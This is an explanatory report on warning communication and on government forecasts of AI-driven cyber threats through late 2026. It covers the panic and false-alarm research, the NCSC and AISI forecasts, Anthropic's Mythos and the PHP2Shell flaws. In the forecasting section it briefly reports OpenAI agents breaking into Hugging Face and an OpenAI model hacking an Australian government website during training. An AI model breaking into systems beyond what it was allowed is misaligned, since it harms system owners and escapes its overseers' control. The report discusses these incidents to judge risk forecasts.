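The finding that panic is rare has other limits. Quarantelli's remark was an expert's recollection, and Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters to calculate how often panic occurs. In *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, Clarke (2003) claims only that panic is rare "at least in the United States". But Mawson (2005) reviewed combat, air raids, fires and disasters, and also found that mass panic was uncommon and that people mostly helped one another.

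Panic does happen in some situations. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that must usually occur together:

- People think they are about to be trapped in a confined space.
- The ways out seem to be closing quickly.
- Running seems to be the only way to survive.
- Nobody is there to help.

A household that hears in March that computers might fail in December meets none of these conditions. A depositor in a bank run comes much closer to meeting them, because the chance to withdraw money really is running out. Quarantelli left financial panics to economists, so central banks shouldn't take reassurance from his findings.

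### Empty shelves without panic

Supermarket shelves can empty without any shopper overreacting. People often call it panic when this happens, but Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* explains that the word implies overreaction.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, each household buys one pack of bottled water a week. The shops hold 15,000 packs and receive 10,000 more each week. Officials advise everyone to keep one spare pack, and every household tries to buy two before the next delivery. The shops run out after serving 7,500 households, and the other 2,500 get nothing. Once people hear about the shortage, they have a good reason to shop early next time, even if they think the original danger was trivial. Some Chicago residents gave much the same reason for storing water before Y2K.

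Now suppose officials give the same advice ten weeks ahead, and a tenth of the households buy their spare pack each week. Weekly sales rise to 11,000. The shops can supply the extra 1,000 packs a week from stock for five weeks, which gives them time to order more for the other five. Delaying a warning for fear of a rush on the shops may therefore cause that rush.

### Officials who fear panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that leaders can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves. They draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Their evidence is a collection of examples, which can't show how often any of this happens.

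The utility at Three Mile Island played down the accident to limit "panic and concern". Clarke also describes how the US Army said that none of the chemicals could escape during its programme to destroy its chemical weapons. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, the Army assured people living nearby that they had never been in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, which could make them slower to believe its instructions in a serious leak.

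Officials may also hold back because they fear that repeated warnings will tire the public, and this fear has more evidence behind it than the fear of panic. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, notes that flood and bushfire agencies worry about this fatigue and may be tempted to play down a threat or wait too long to announce it.

### Do false alarms wear people out?

A false-alarm effect is a weaker response to a warning after earlier warnings were not followed by harm. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in laboratory experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again to see whether they took the second threat less seriously. In one version, he gave three warnings over three minutes and let people protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon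 as the first warning began. After a false alarm, people were less afraid and less likely to protect themselves. But the volunteers faced the same threat from the same person within a short time, which made it unusually easy to learn to discount it.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes offer a way to study warning fatigue outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

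Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but had no data on who heard a warning or took shelter. Areas with more false alarms might also differ in ways their statistical controls missed. Anecdotes can't resolve these problems. The forecaster James Spann blamed false alarms for deaths in 2011 around Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. That rate was barely above the national average.

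*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled the false-alarm rate. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended when to salt, using a different probability threshold for each group. The table covers all 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing, and its figures for missed freezes are calculated from LeClerc's counts.

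| Aid recommends salt if chance of freezing is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the recommended choice no more often than students who saw no recommendation. Compliance was low when the aid recommended salt almost every night, but it was lowest when the aid gave the fewest false alarms, probably because that aid also missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Students said they trusted that aid the most, so high trust in a survey may not mean that people will act on the advice.

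LeClerc then compared two ways of improving the 20% aid. Raising its threshold to 30%, which cut the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60%, did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing students the chance of freezing alongside the recommendation raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. A student who is told there is a 22% chance of freezing has less reason to think the forecast was wrong if the night turns out mild.

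### Why the tornado studies disagree

Surveys of people who had lived through tornado warnings have given conflicting answers. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. People were less likely to shelter or take any other precaution in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The researchers estimated that someone with a 60% chance of acting would have about a 55% chance in a county where that share was ten percentage points higher. They believed this was the first direct evidence of its kind and urged caution about it.

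The people interviewed had barely noticed the false alarms. In most areas more than half the warnings were false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale from one to ten. The actual proportion of false alarms in an area did not predict how common people thought they were, and this perception did not predict how people acted. False alarms might still have affected people through habit, or through neighbours and local broadcasters who had stopped taking warnings seriously. The proportion of false alarms might also be a proxy for some other difference between areas.

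In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have acted. That needn't mean that false alarms encourage caution, because people who pay close attention to warnings probably notice more false alarms.

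Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **What they measured:** Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the other two teams relied on what people said they had done. Trainor and colleagues asked soon after the storm, when memories were fresher.
- **How much the ratio varied:** in the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of people lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county with two false warnings and a county with twenty both score 100%, although residents of the second have had far more chance to grow tired of them.
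- **What counts as false:** officially, a warning is a false alarm if the tornado strikes a different place from the one forecast. Someone who saw the damage in the next town may call it a near miss and be quicker to shelter next time.

Reviewers also sometimes oversimplify a result. Lim and colleagues list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment among those that found no false-alarm effect. A small reduction in the false-alarm rate, from 64% to 60%, did have no effect, but LeClerc and Joslyn also concluded that very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions.

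The false-alarm effect for tornadoes is probably real but modest, and officials can't remove it just by warning less often. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings will miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter calculated that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading false alarms against missed tornadoes.

### Does fear make people prepare?

Psychologists long had trouble saying whether frightening messages work. Boster, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, described results in which strong fear persuaded people more than mild fear in some cases and less in others. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation, the extended parallel process model. In her account, someone who hears a warning makes two judgements:

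1. Is the threat serious, and could it happen to me? If not, the person ignores the message.
2. Is there an action that works, and could I manage it? If so, the person tries to control the danger, for example by storing water. If not, the person tries to control the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

Suppose a bank warns customers that criminals can now imitate a relative's voice by phone. Under Witte's model, customers who also learn to hang up and ring the relative's usual number would be expected to do so. Those who hear only that the imitations are perfect may decide there is no point in thinking about the threat.

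Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and similar theories in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with milder messages or none. By a common conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share of households storing water from 20% to about 30%. Most of the messages were about health, and many experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

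The messages worked better when they described an effective action, as Witte predicted, and when they asked people to do something only once. Messages that described no action still helped a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired on average, although some individuals may have responded with denial. This counts against Witte's prediction that frightening messages backfire when they offer no effective action. It also weakens the case for withholding a warning until officials have perfect advice to go with it.

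How officials deliver a warning also affects whether people think they are at risk, as Mileti and Peek (2000) argue in their work on nuclear emergencies.

### What does it cost to admit uncertainty?

In five experiments with 5,780 people, giving a numerical range for an uncertain figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes the experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, in which people read facts such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. A vague remark that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more than a range did. Officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know, but on this evidence an official who expects between 2% and 6% of systems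 to fail should give that range.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read an open description of a vaccine's drawbacks, and others read vague reassurance. The open description made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

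The case for openness, despite its immediate drawbacks, depends partly on how often officials will need the public's trust again. Suppose candour reduces uptake of one vaccine by five percentage points, while vagueness reduces uptake of every later vaccine by two. After three later vaccines, the losses from vagueness add up to six points, more than the loss from candour. These figures are hypothetical, and the experiment by Petersen and colleagues can't supply real ones because it did not follow people through later campaigns. But the argument for openness is stronger for a health agency than for a temporary office like the one that ran the American Y2K campaign.

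### Messages about AI

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern in every group.

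This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about politics, because parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, even if readers' concern is not limited in the same way. Participants also answered shortly after reading a few headlines, and a government that repeated such a message for years might get a different response. The experiments measured worry, so they can't show whether anyone would update their software or store water.

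The older research fills some of these gaps, but its relevance depends on the kind of harm. If an AI-related fault cut off payments or electricity, households would experience an ordinary outage, and the research on panic should apply about as well as it does to storms. The main exception would be fear of losing access to money. Fear-appeal research also applies to harm that people can reduce themselves, such as fraud. It is less useful for loss of control over an advanced AI system, which no household can prevent. An individual could at most support a policy or join a campaign, and few of the health messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed asked for anything similar.

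The studies of candour apply less directly to advanced AI. Van der Bles and colleagues put ranges around quantities that statisticians had measured, and Petersen and colleagues described vaccines that doctors had tested in trials. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely. An official who said "between 1% and 20%" would be summarising those opinions, and the public might reasonably trust that range less than one based on measurements.

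The findings on false alarms are the hardest to apply to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people soon know whether a tornado came. Many warnings about AI have no date, so they never clearly become false, though people may still tire of hearing them. The tornado studies and Breznitz's experiments also examined repeated warnings of the same danger, so they don't show that people who remember Y2K as a hoax will ignore a warning about AI. Officials would need evidence of that before blaming Y2K when people ignore AI warnings.

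## What have governments forecast about advanced AI, and how have the forecasts done?

Governments and their advisers have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Their forecasts of harm from AI are much harder to judge, because many have deadlines in 2027 or 2028 and others have no deadline or no stated probability. British forecasts are among the easiest to check, because officials attach numbers to many of the words they use for likelihood.

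### AI in the British risk register

The July 2026 edition of Britain's National Risk Register covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials score each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. According to the UK government's guide, a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25%, and 5 means above 25%. Impact runs from "minor" to "catastrophic" and depends mainly on the worst consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and security.

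The guide describes seven new risks:

- Digital resilience failure
- A cyber attack on data infrastructure
- Other disruption to data infrastructure
- A cyber attack on water infrastructure
- Interference in democracy
- Serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- Accidental damage to the national gas network

The Cabinet Office's press release also counts cyber attacks on police systems among the seven. The guide does not list them, though they may belong under criminal justice.

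Officials gave digital resilience failure a 4 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, which means they think there is a 5–25% chance of it within five years. They based the category on the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which disabled more than 8 million Windows computers and involved neither an attack nor AI. That outage can't show whether the likelihood score is right, because outages on the register's scale would score a 4 whether they happened on average once every 20 years (about a 22% chance of at least one in five years) or once every 90 years (about 5%).

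AI could make such an outage more likely even if no attack causes it directly. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, quotes Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, who says AI-assisted hackers force the owners of important systems to choose between installing security fixes very quickly, which risks breaking something, and waiting, which leaves the systems exposed. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, blamed hurried updates for some of the outages of November 2026. The register scores cyber attacks and technical failures separately, but a wave of attacks could also lead to technical failures.

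The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem like climate change. It analyses AI in a separate document and gives it no likelihood score. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that all risks were under review and that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government added seven risks that July, but loss of control was not among them.

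In October, however, the government committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ministers evidently take the danger seriously, but the register contains no forecast of it that anyone could check.

### How likely is "highly likely"?

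The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, words its forecasts using the "probability yardstick" shared by British intelligence analysts, which gives each set phrase a probability range. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

The first forecast in the table comes from an NCSC assessment published in January 2024, and the next four come from NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, made the sixth in a speech quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The last comes from the agency's annual review of 3 November 2026.

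| Date | Forecast | Chance | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | 95–100% | Serious incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| May 2025 | AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers | 95–100% | Probably right |
| May 2025 | AI helps skilled attackers find unknown flaws by 2027 | 80–90% | Right |
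| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | 40–50% | No agreed measure |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | Disputable |
| June 2026 | Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | 80–90% | Open |
| Nov 2026 | A ransomware attack on infrastructure involves AI-powered malware by 2028 | 80–90% | Open |

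The evidence on the speed of attacks comes from Sergej Epp, security chief at the firm Sysdig. He calculated that eight years ago attackers took an average of 847 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, that the average was 23 days in 2025, and that in early 2026 they exploited most flaws within a day. The first two figures are averages, which a few very slow cases could raise, while the last describes the typical flaw. Attacks have therefore probably sped up less than the figures suggest, though they have fairly clearly sped up.

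In May 2026 Google said it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, and that the group had been planning to exploit it on a large scale. The NCSC had expected skilled attackers to use AI this way, but it had also written that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. One case doesn't refute that forecast, but it suggests that criminals were catching up faster than the agency expected.

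The NCSC gave about a 30% chance of fully automated advanced attacks by the forecast's deadline. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The forecast's Brier score is a poor 0.49 if these count as fully automated advanced attacks, and a good 0.09 if they don't and nothing else does by the deadline.

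The NCSC forecast that attackers who chose to automate their work would still need skilled people involved. The OpenAI incidents had no such attacker, so the agency could fairly say that its forecast about criminals and states still stands. But it underestimated what AI systems could do. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still expected attackers to use AI mainly to speed up familiar techniques.

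### The two-year warning

The November forecast changed as people repeated it. The annual review called an AI-assisted ransomware attack "highly likely". The headline of NCSC's own *Cyber chief* said the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years, which leaves out the 10–20% chance that none happens. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* left out that chance too. The trade association techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* instead weakened the forecast, saying such malware would "likely" feature in an attack. Most readers would take the two phrases to mean the same thing, but on the yardstick the change lowers the forecast from 80–90% to 55–75%. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* had made the same change to Horne's June forecast.

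The deadline is also unclear. "Within two years" ends in November 2028, but "by 2028" could mean before that year begins. An attack in the summer of 2028 would fall within the first deadline but possibly not the second.

This forecast would be quite easy to fulfil by either deadline. Britain's critical infrastructure includes food, finance and health care as well as power stations, and the forecast requires only that AI-powered malware is used in an attack, not that any service stops. Horne's speech was much more alarming. He told leaders that if they failed to act, they might one day have to answer for empty shops, power cuts and bankrupt companies, but he gave no probability for these outcomes. He also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but "real prospect" is not one of the terms on the yardstick.

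The register's general entry for cyber attacks gives a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a moderate impact. This and the NCSC's forecast of 80–90% can both be right, because the register's estimate is for a reasonable worst case, while the NCSC's was for any ransomware attack on infrastructure that involved AI-powered malware. But a hospital manager who read only the register would get a very different idea of the risk from one who read only the NCSC's forecast.

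It may also be hard to tell whether AI was involved. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that in October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets and raised the temperature in some units above 50°C, so shops had to throw food away. The article doesn't say whether the hackers used AI. If criminals did the same in Britain and demanded a ransom, investigators would have to work out how the criminals had written their software. The NCSC may be able to do that with classified information, but outsiders would have to trust the agency on whether its own forecast had come true.

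### Forecasts of what AI can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful models, publishes a more precise measure. It estimates the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it found that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and in May it said new models had exceeded both trends.

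The difference between the two figures grows quickly. Suppose a model can now complete a one-hour task:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |

A security team planning two years ahead would have prepared for a model that could do a day's work if it used the November figure, or most of a week's work if it used the February figure. Representative Horn similarly underestimated Y2K repairs by assuming that agencies would continue at their early pace.

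AISI did well to publish a number precise enough to be proved wrong, and to correct it within three months. But a model that completes a long task in a test may achieve much less against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond. Task length measures what a model can do under test conditions, and nobody has shown how to estimate the number of successful attacks from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found a similar error outside government. It reported in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Those experts used their own judgement, while AISI fitted a trend to test results, so the error isn't limited to one method. Both may have given too much weight to years when progress was slower. In November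 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that frontier AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", according to Cyprus Mail. That was too strong, since some forecasters had expected very fast progress, but it fairly described most official and expert forecasts.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 avoided this mistake mainly by not choosing a forecast. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments. They thought that by 2030 progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply, and they did not say how likely each was. This was an honest summary of expert disagreement, but hardly anything that happens could contradict it. The report is more useful as a record of the state of AI at the time. It noted that nobody had reported a cyber attack that was autonomous from start to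 finish, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Was Mythos a false alarm?

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos found it and several dozen other problems in two days, using about $20,000 of computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. Anthropic worked with about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws, and said it had no plans to release the model to the general public. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models.

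On 20 May a Reuters analysis carried by CNA called the early fears overstated. A researcher who had used Mythos said that AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher thought the hard part was checking the flaws and fixing them without breaking anything. Kaiser pointed out that criminals could already complete a ransomware attack in under an hour, and that most threats still didn't rely on AI. Mythos also needed a lot of computing power and a carefully designed set-up, which limited who could use it.

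The analysis also included evidence on the other side. Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so less skilled people could use it to find flaws. A banking technologist expected the barriers of cost and set-up to fall quickly. Only nine days earlier, Google had announced that the cybercrime group had used AI to discover a flaw.

Much of this dispute was about timing. The sceptics doubted that access to a model like Mythos would *immediately* let criminals do things they couldn't do before, and after a month they seemed to be right. Anthropic had warned about what would happen as the capability spread. A quiet month is weak evidence about that, because Anthropic was restricting access to the model. The restrictions and early repairs may also have prevented some attacks, which would make the warning partly self-defeating, but nobody has measured how many attacks they prevented.

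Events over the next six months partly supported both sides. In October AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and governments and companies took sites offline while they fixed the flaws. Anthropic had warned of flaws in software that almost everyone uses, and the sceptics had said that fixing them would be the hard part. At HackerOne, a company that helps firms sort reports of flaws, the average repair time had already risen from 160 days to 230 in a year, while the number of reports rose by 76%.

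The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 gave the sceptics more support. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack. But Anthropic's warning didn't depend on a new class of attack, since criminals could do great damage with thousands of ordinary flaws if they found them before the owners did.

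ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports another finding from the review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of those routes was the exploitation of software that faces the public internet, and exploiting a flaw that AI had discovered would usually fall into that category.

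Mythos was therefore a poor example of a false alarm. The claim about its capabilities has held up well, though the strongest fears of immediate harm have not, and seven months is too short to judge the rest.

### Counting the harm

The NCSC's annual count of serious cyber incidents should be a good test of its forecasts. The NCSC recorded 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. The next year it recorded 204, the most ever, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The count for the year to August 2026 was 80.

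In the autumn of 2025, the January 2024 forecast appeared to be coming true. A year later the count had fallen by 61%, while AI had become much better at hacking. The other counts changed less. Reports to the agency rose from 1,727 to 1,831, and incidents that needed its help fell from 429 to 337.

The fall in serious incidents is puzzling because Horne said in April 2026 that the number of incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At the previous year's rate of 17 a month, the agency would have passed 80 nationally significant incidents in late January. Horne may have meant incidents of all kinds, or the agency may have later changed how it classified them. Until the agency explains the fall, these counts are not good evidence either that the AI threat was exaggerated or that British defences worked.

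A count of incidents is also a crude measure of harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused severe and prolonged disruption but counts as only one incident. And the count can't show how many attacks would have happened without AI.

There are hardly any outcomes against which to check forecasts of the worst harms. The NCSC's top category, a "national cyber emergency", involves serious disruption to critical infrastructure or loss of life. None of the 204 incidents in the year to August 2025 reached it, according to CPO Magazine. Eighteen were in the next category down, including the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. One year without an emergency is very weak evidence about the risk, because even if the chance were 50% a year, half of all years would pass without one.

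The United States has a comparable six-level scale, which appears in a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Level zero, or "white", is an unconfirmed or trivial incident, and level three, "orange", is one that will probably have a measurable effect on security, public safety or the economy. Level five, "black", is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. In a major incident, a special group would coordinate the federal response, with the FBI investigating the attackers and the cybersecurity agency CISA helping the victims.

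Officials use a severity scale to classify an incident that has begun, not to estimate how likely a black incident is. Readers could easily have missed this in November 2026, when Newsweek reported after a week of outages that the US had "drawn up plans" for a black incident. The government had first published the response plan in 2016 and released the draft update in December 2024.

### Who reports, and who checks?

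For Y2K, compliance meant that a computer could handle dates after 1999. AI has no such single fix. Governments can ask whether AI developers follow safety rules and whether the owners of ordinary computers have fixed the flaws that AI helps attackers find. No government appears to publish a readiness rate for either group.

Several governments have set rules for AI developers or agreed on commitments with them. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord.

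| Rule | What the largest developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Mainly the developer; the EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Mainly the developer; the state can seek fines |
| New York | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Mainly the developer; a state office will oversee it |
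| US accord | Keep internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | The auditor, with no legal enforcement |

These rules mostly produce incident reports and descriptions of developers' procedures. A regulator could announce that every large developer had filed a safety plan, but the public would learn little about whether the plans work. Countries similarly earned points for having pandemic plans. Outside testing is more informative, and Britain is giving AISI another £120 million for it. But testing a model can't show whether a hospital is ready for someone who misuses the model.

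For system owners, the closest figure to a readiness rate comes from POST, the UK Parliament's research office. In 2024, 28% of the public sector's IT estate was reported as "risky legacy" systems. The other 72% was not necessarily ready, since a new system may lack the latest security fixes. Some of the old systems may be safe because they are not connected to the internet.

British officials have also given different public accounts of how ready the government is. Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of the government's cyber services, told a UK parliamentary committee that departments and the wider public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". When the new register came out in July 2026, the minister Darren Jones said "we are well prepared". Jones was talking about emergencies in general, so the statements don't directly contradict each other, but a household that heard only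 Jones would hardly guess Brunton-Spall's assessment.

The NCSC publishes other figures that suggest progress. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme, rose by almost 20% in a year, and enrolment in its Early Warning service rose by 52%. It also sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations about the PHP flaws. These figures don't show what share of organisations is protected, and organisations that receive an alert may not fix the flaw. In November 2023, criminals disabled the computers of the Western Isles council, Comhairle nan Eilean Siar. Many of the weaknesses they used had been on record since 2021–22, but nobody had fixed them.

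Two planned measures will add some information. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require regulated organisations to report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours. These reports should improve the count of failures but won't cover repairs. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to simulated cyber attacks. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* describes this as the country's largest home defence exercise in decades. The exercise could expose serious weaknesses in the government's crisis response, but officials will be testing themselves and won't learn how many water companies or hospitals have installed the latest fixes.

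## How did governments address the public during the software flaws and outages of late 2026?

Governments gave the public three messages in October and November 2026. Cyber security agencies told website operators to fix two serious flaws immediately or take their sites offline. The British government advised households to keep three days' food and water. US officials said after a run of outages that nobody had attacked the country. Only the warning to operators described a specific danger and a step that would remove it, but most of the affected services that could be counted were still vulnerable two weeks later.

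| | Warning to website operators | Advice to British households | Reassurance after the US outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 October | 22 October | 16–18 November |
| Content | Attackers can take over servers through two flaws in PHP | Storms and other emergencies may interrupt services | Separate failures, not an attack |
| Action offered | Install the fix or go offline | Store basic supplies for three days | Almost none |
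| Measured response | 12.4 million services fixed by 30 October, 29.6 million still vulnerable | Bottled water sales up 67% on the year before, tinned goods up 37% | 46% of likely voters suspected a coordinated attack |

### Patch now or go offline

PHP, a free programming language, runs roughly 70% of the world's websites. The two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without a password. When PHP runs out of memory, it goes straight to its clean-up routine, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Data that PHP was still building stays in memory, and the routine treats it as complete. An attacker who sends a suitable request can exploit that mistake to run commands on the server.

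Most of the dates below come from AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) and AFP's *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The last two come from *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), on the Japanese technology site @IT.

- **1 August:** the security firm Calif finds the flaws and reports them privately. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, finds them independently some weeks later.
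- **16 October:** the White House learns of them.
- **17 October:** someone tries to use the flaws against a decoy server run by Amazon.
- **20 October:** details leak online, a day before the planned release of the fix.
- **21 October:** PHP's developers release the fix, and agencies around the world tell operators to install it immediately or go offline.
- **24 October:** a researcher confirms the first successful attack, also on a decoy server.
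- **26 October:** the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaws.

AI helped find the flaws. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit of PHP's code that OpenAI had paid for, and Wiz used the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling the discovery "a new phase", but Wiz's separate discovery makes AI's role hard to doubt. PHP's small team, which has one full-time employee, had already known about the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent.

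Officials said nothing publicly between 16 October and the leak. A warning without a fix would have shown attackers where to look, so silence was reasonable as long as attackers did not know about the flaws. But at least one attacker apparently knew by 17 October, and operators warned that day could have gone offline. Amazon could not tell whether that attacker's attempt would have worked against a real website, or how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

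The response on 21 October was fast and disruptive. The Dutch government took down its national digital identity service, and French officials took down local government sites, including one for the Paris police. Wikipedia's operator switched off many supporting services. The Dutch cyber security agency also took its site offline, at a time when Dutch operators would have wanted its advice.

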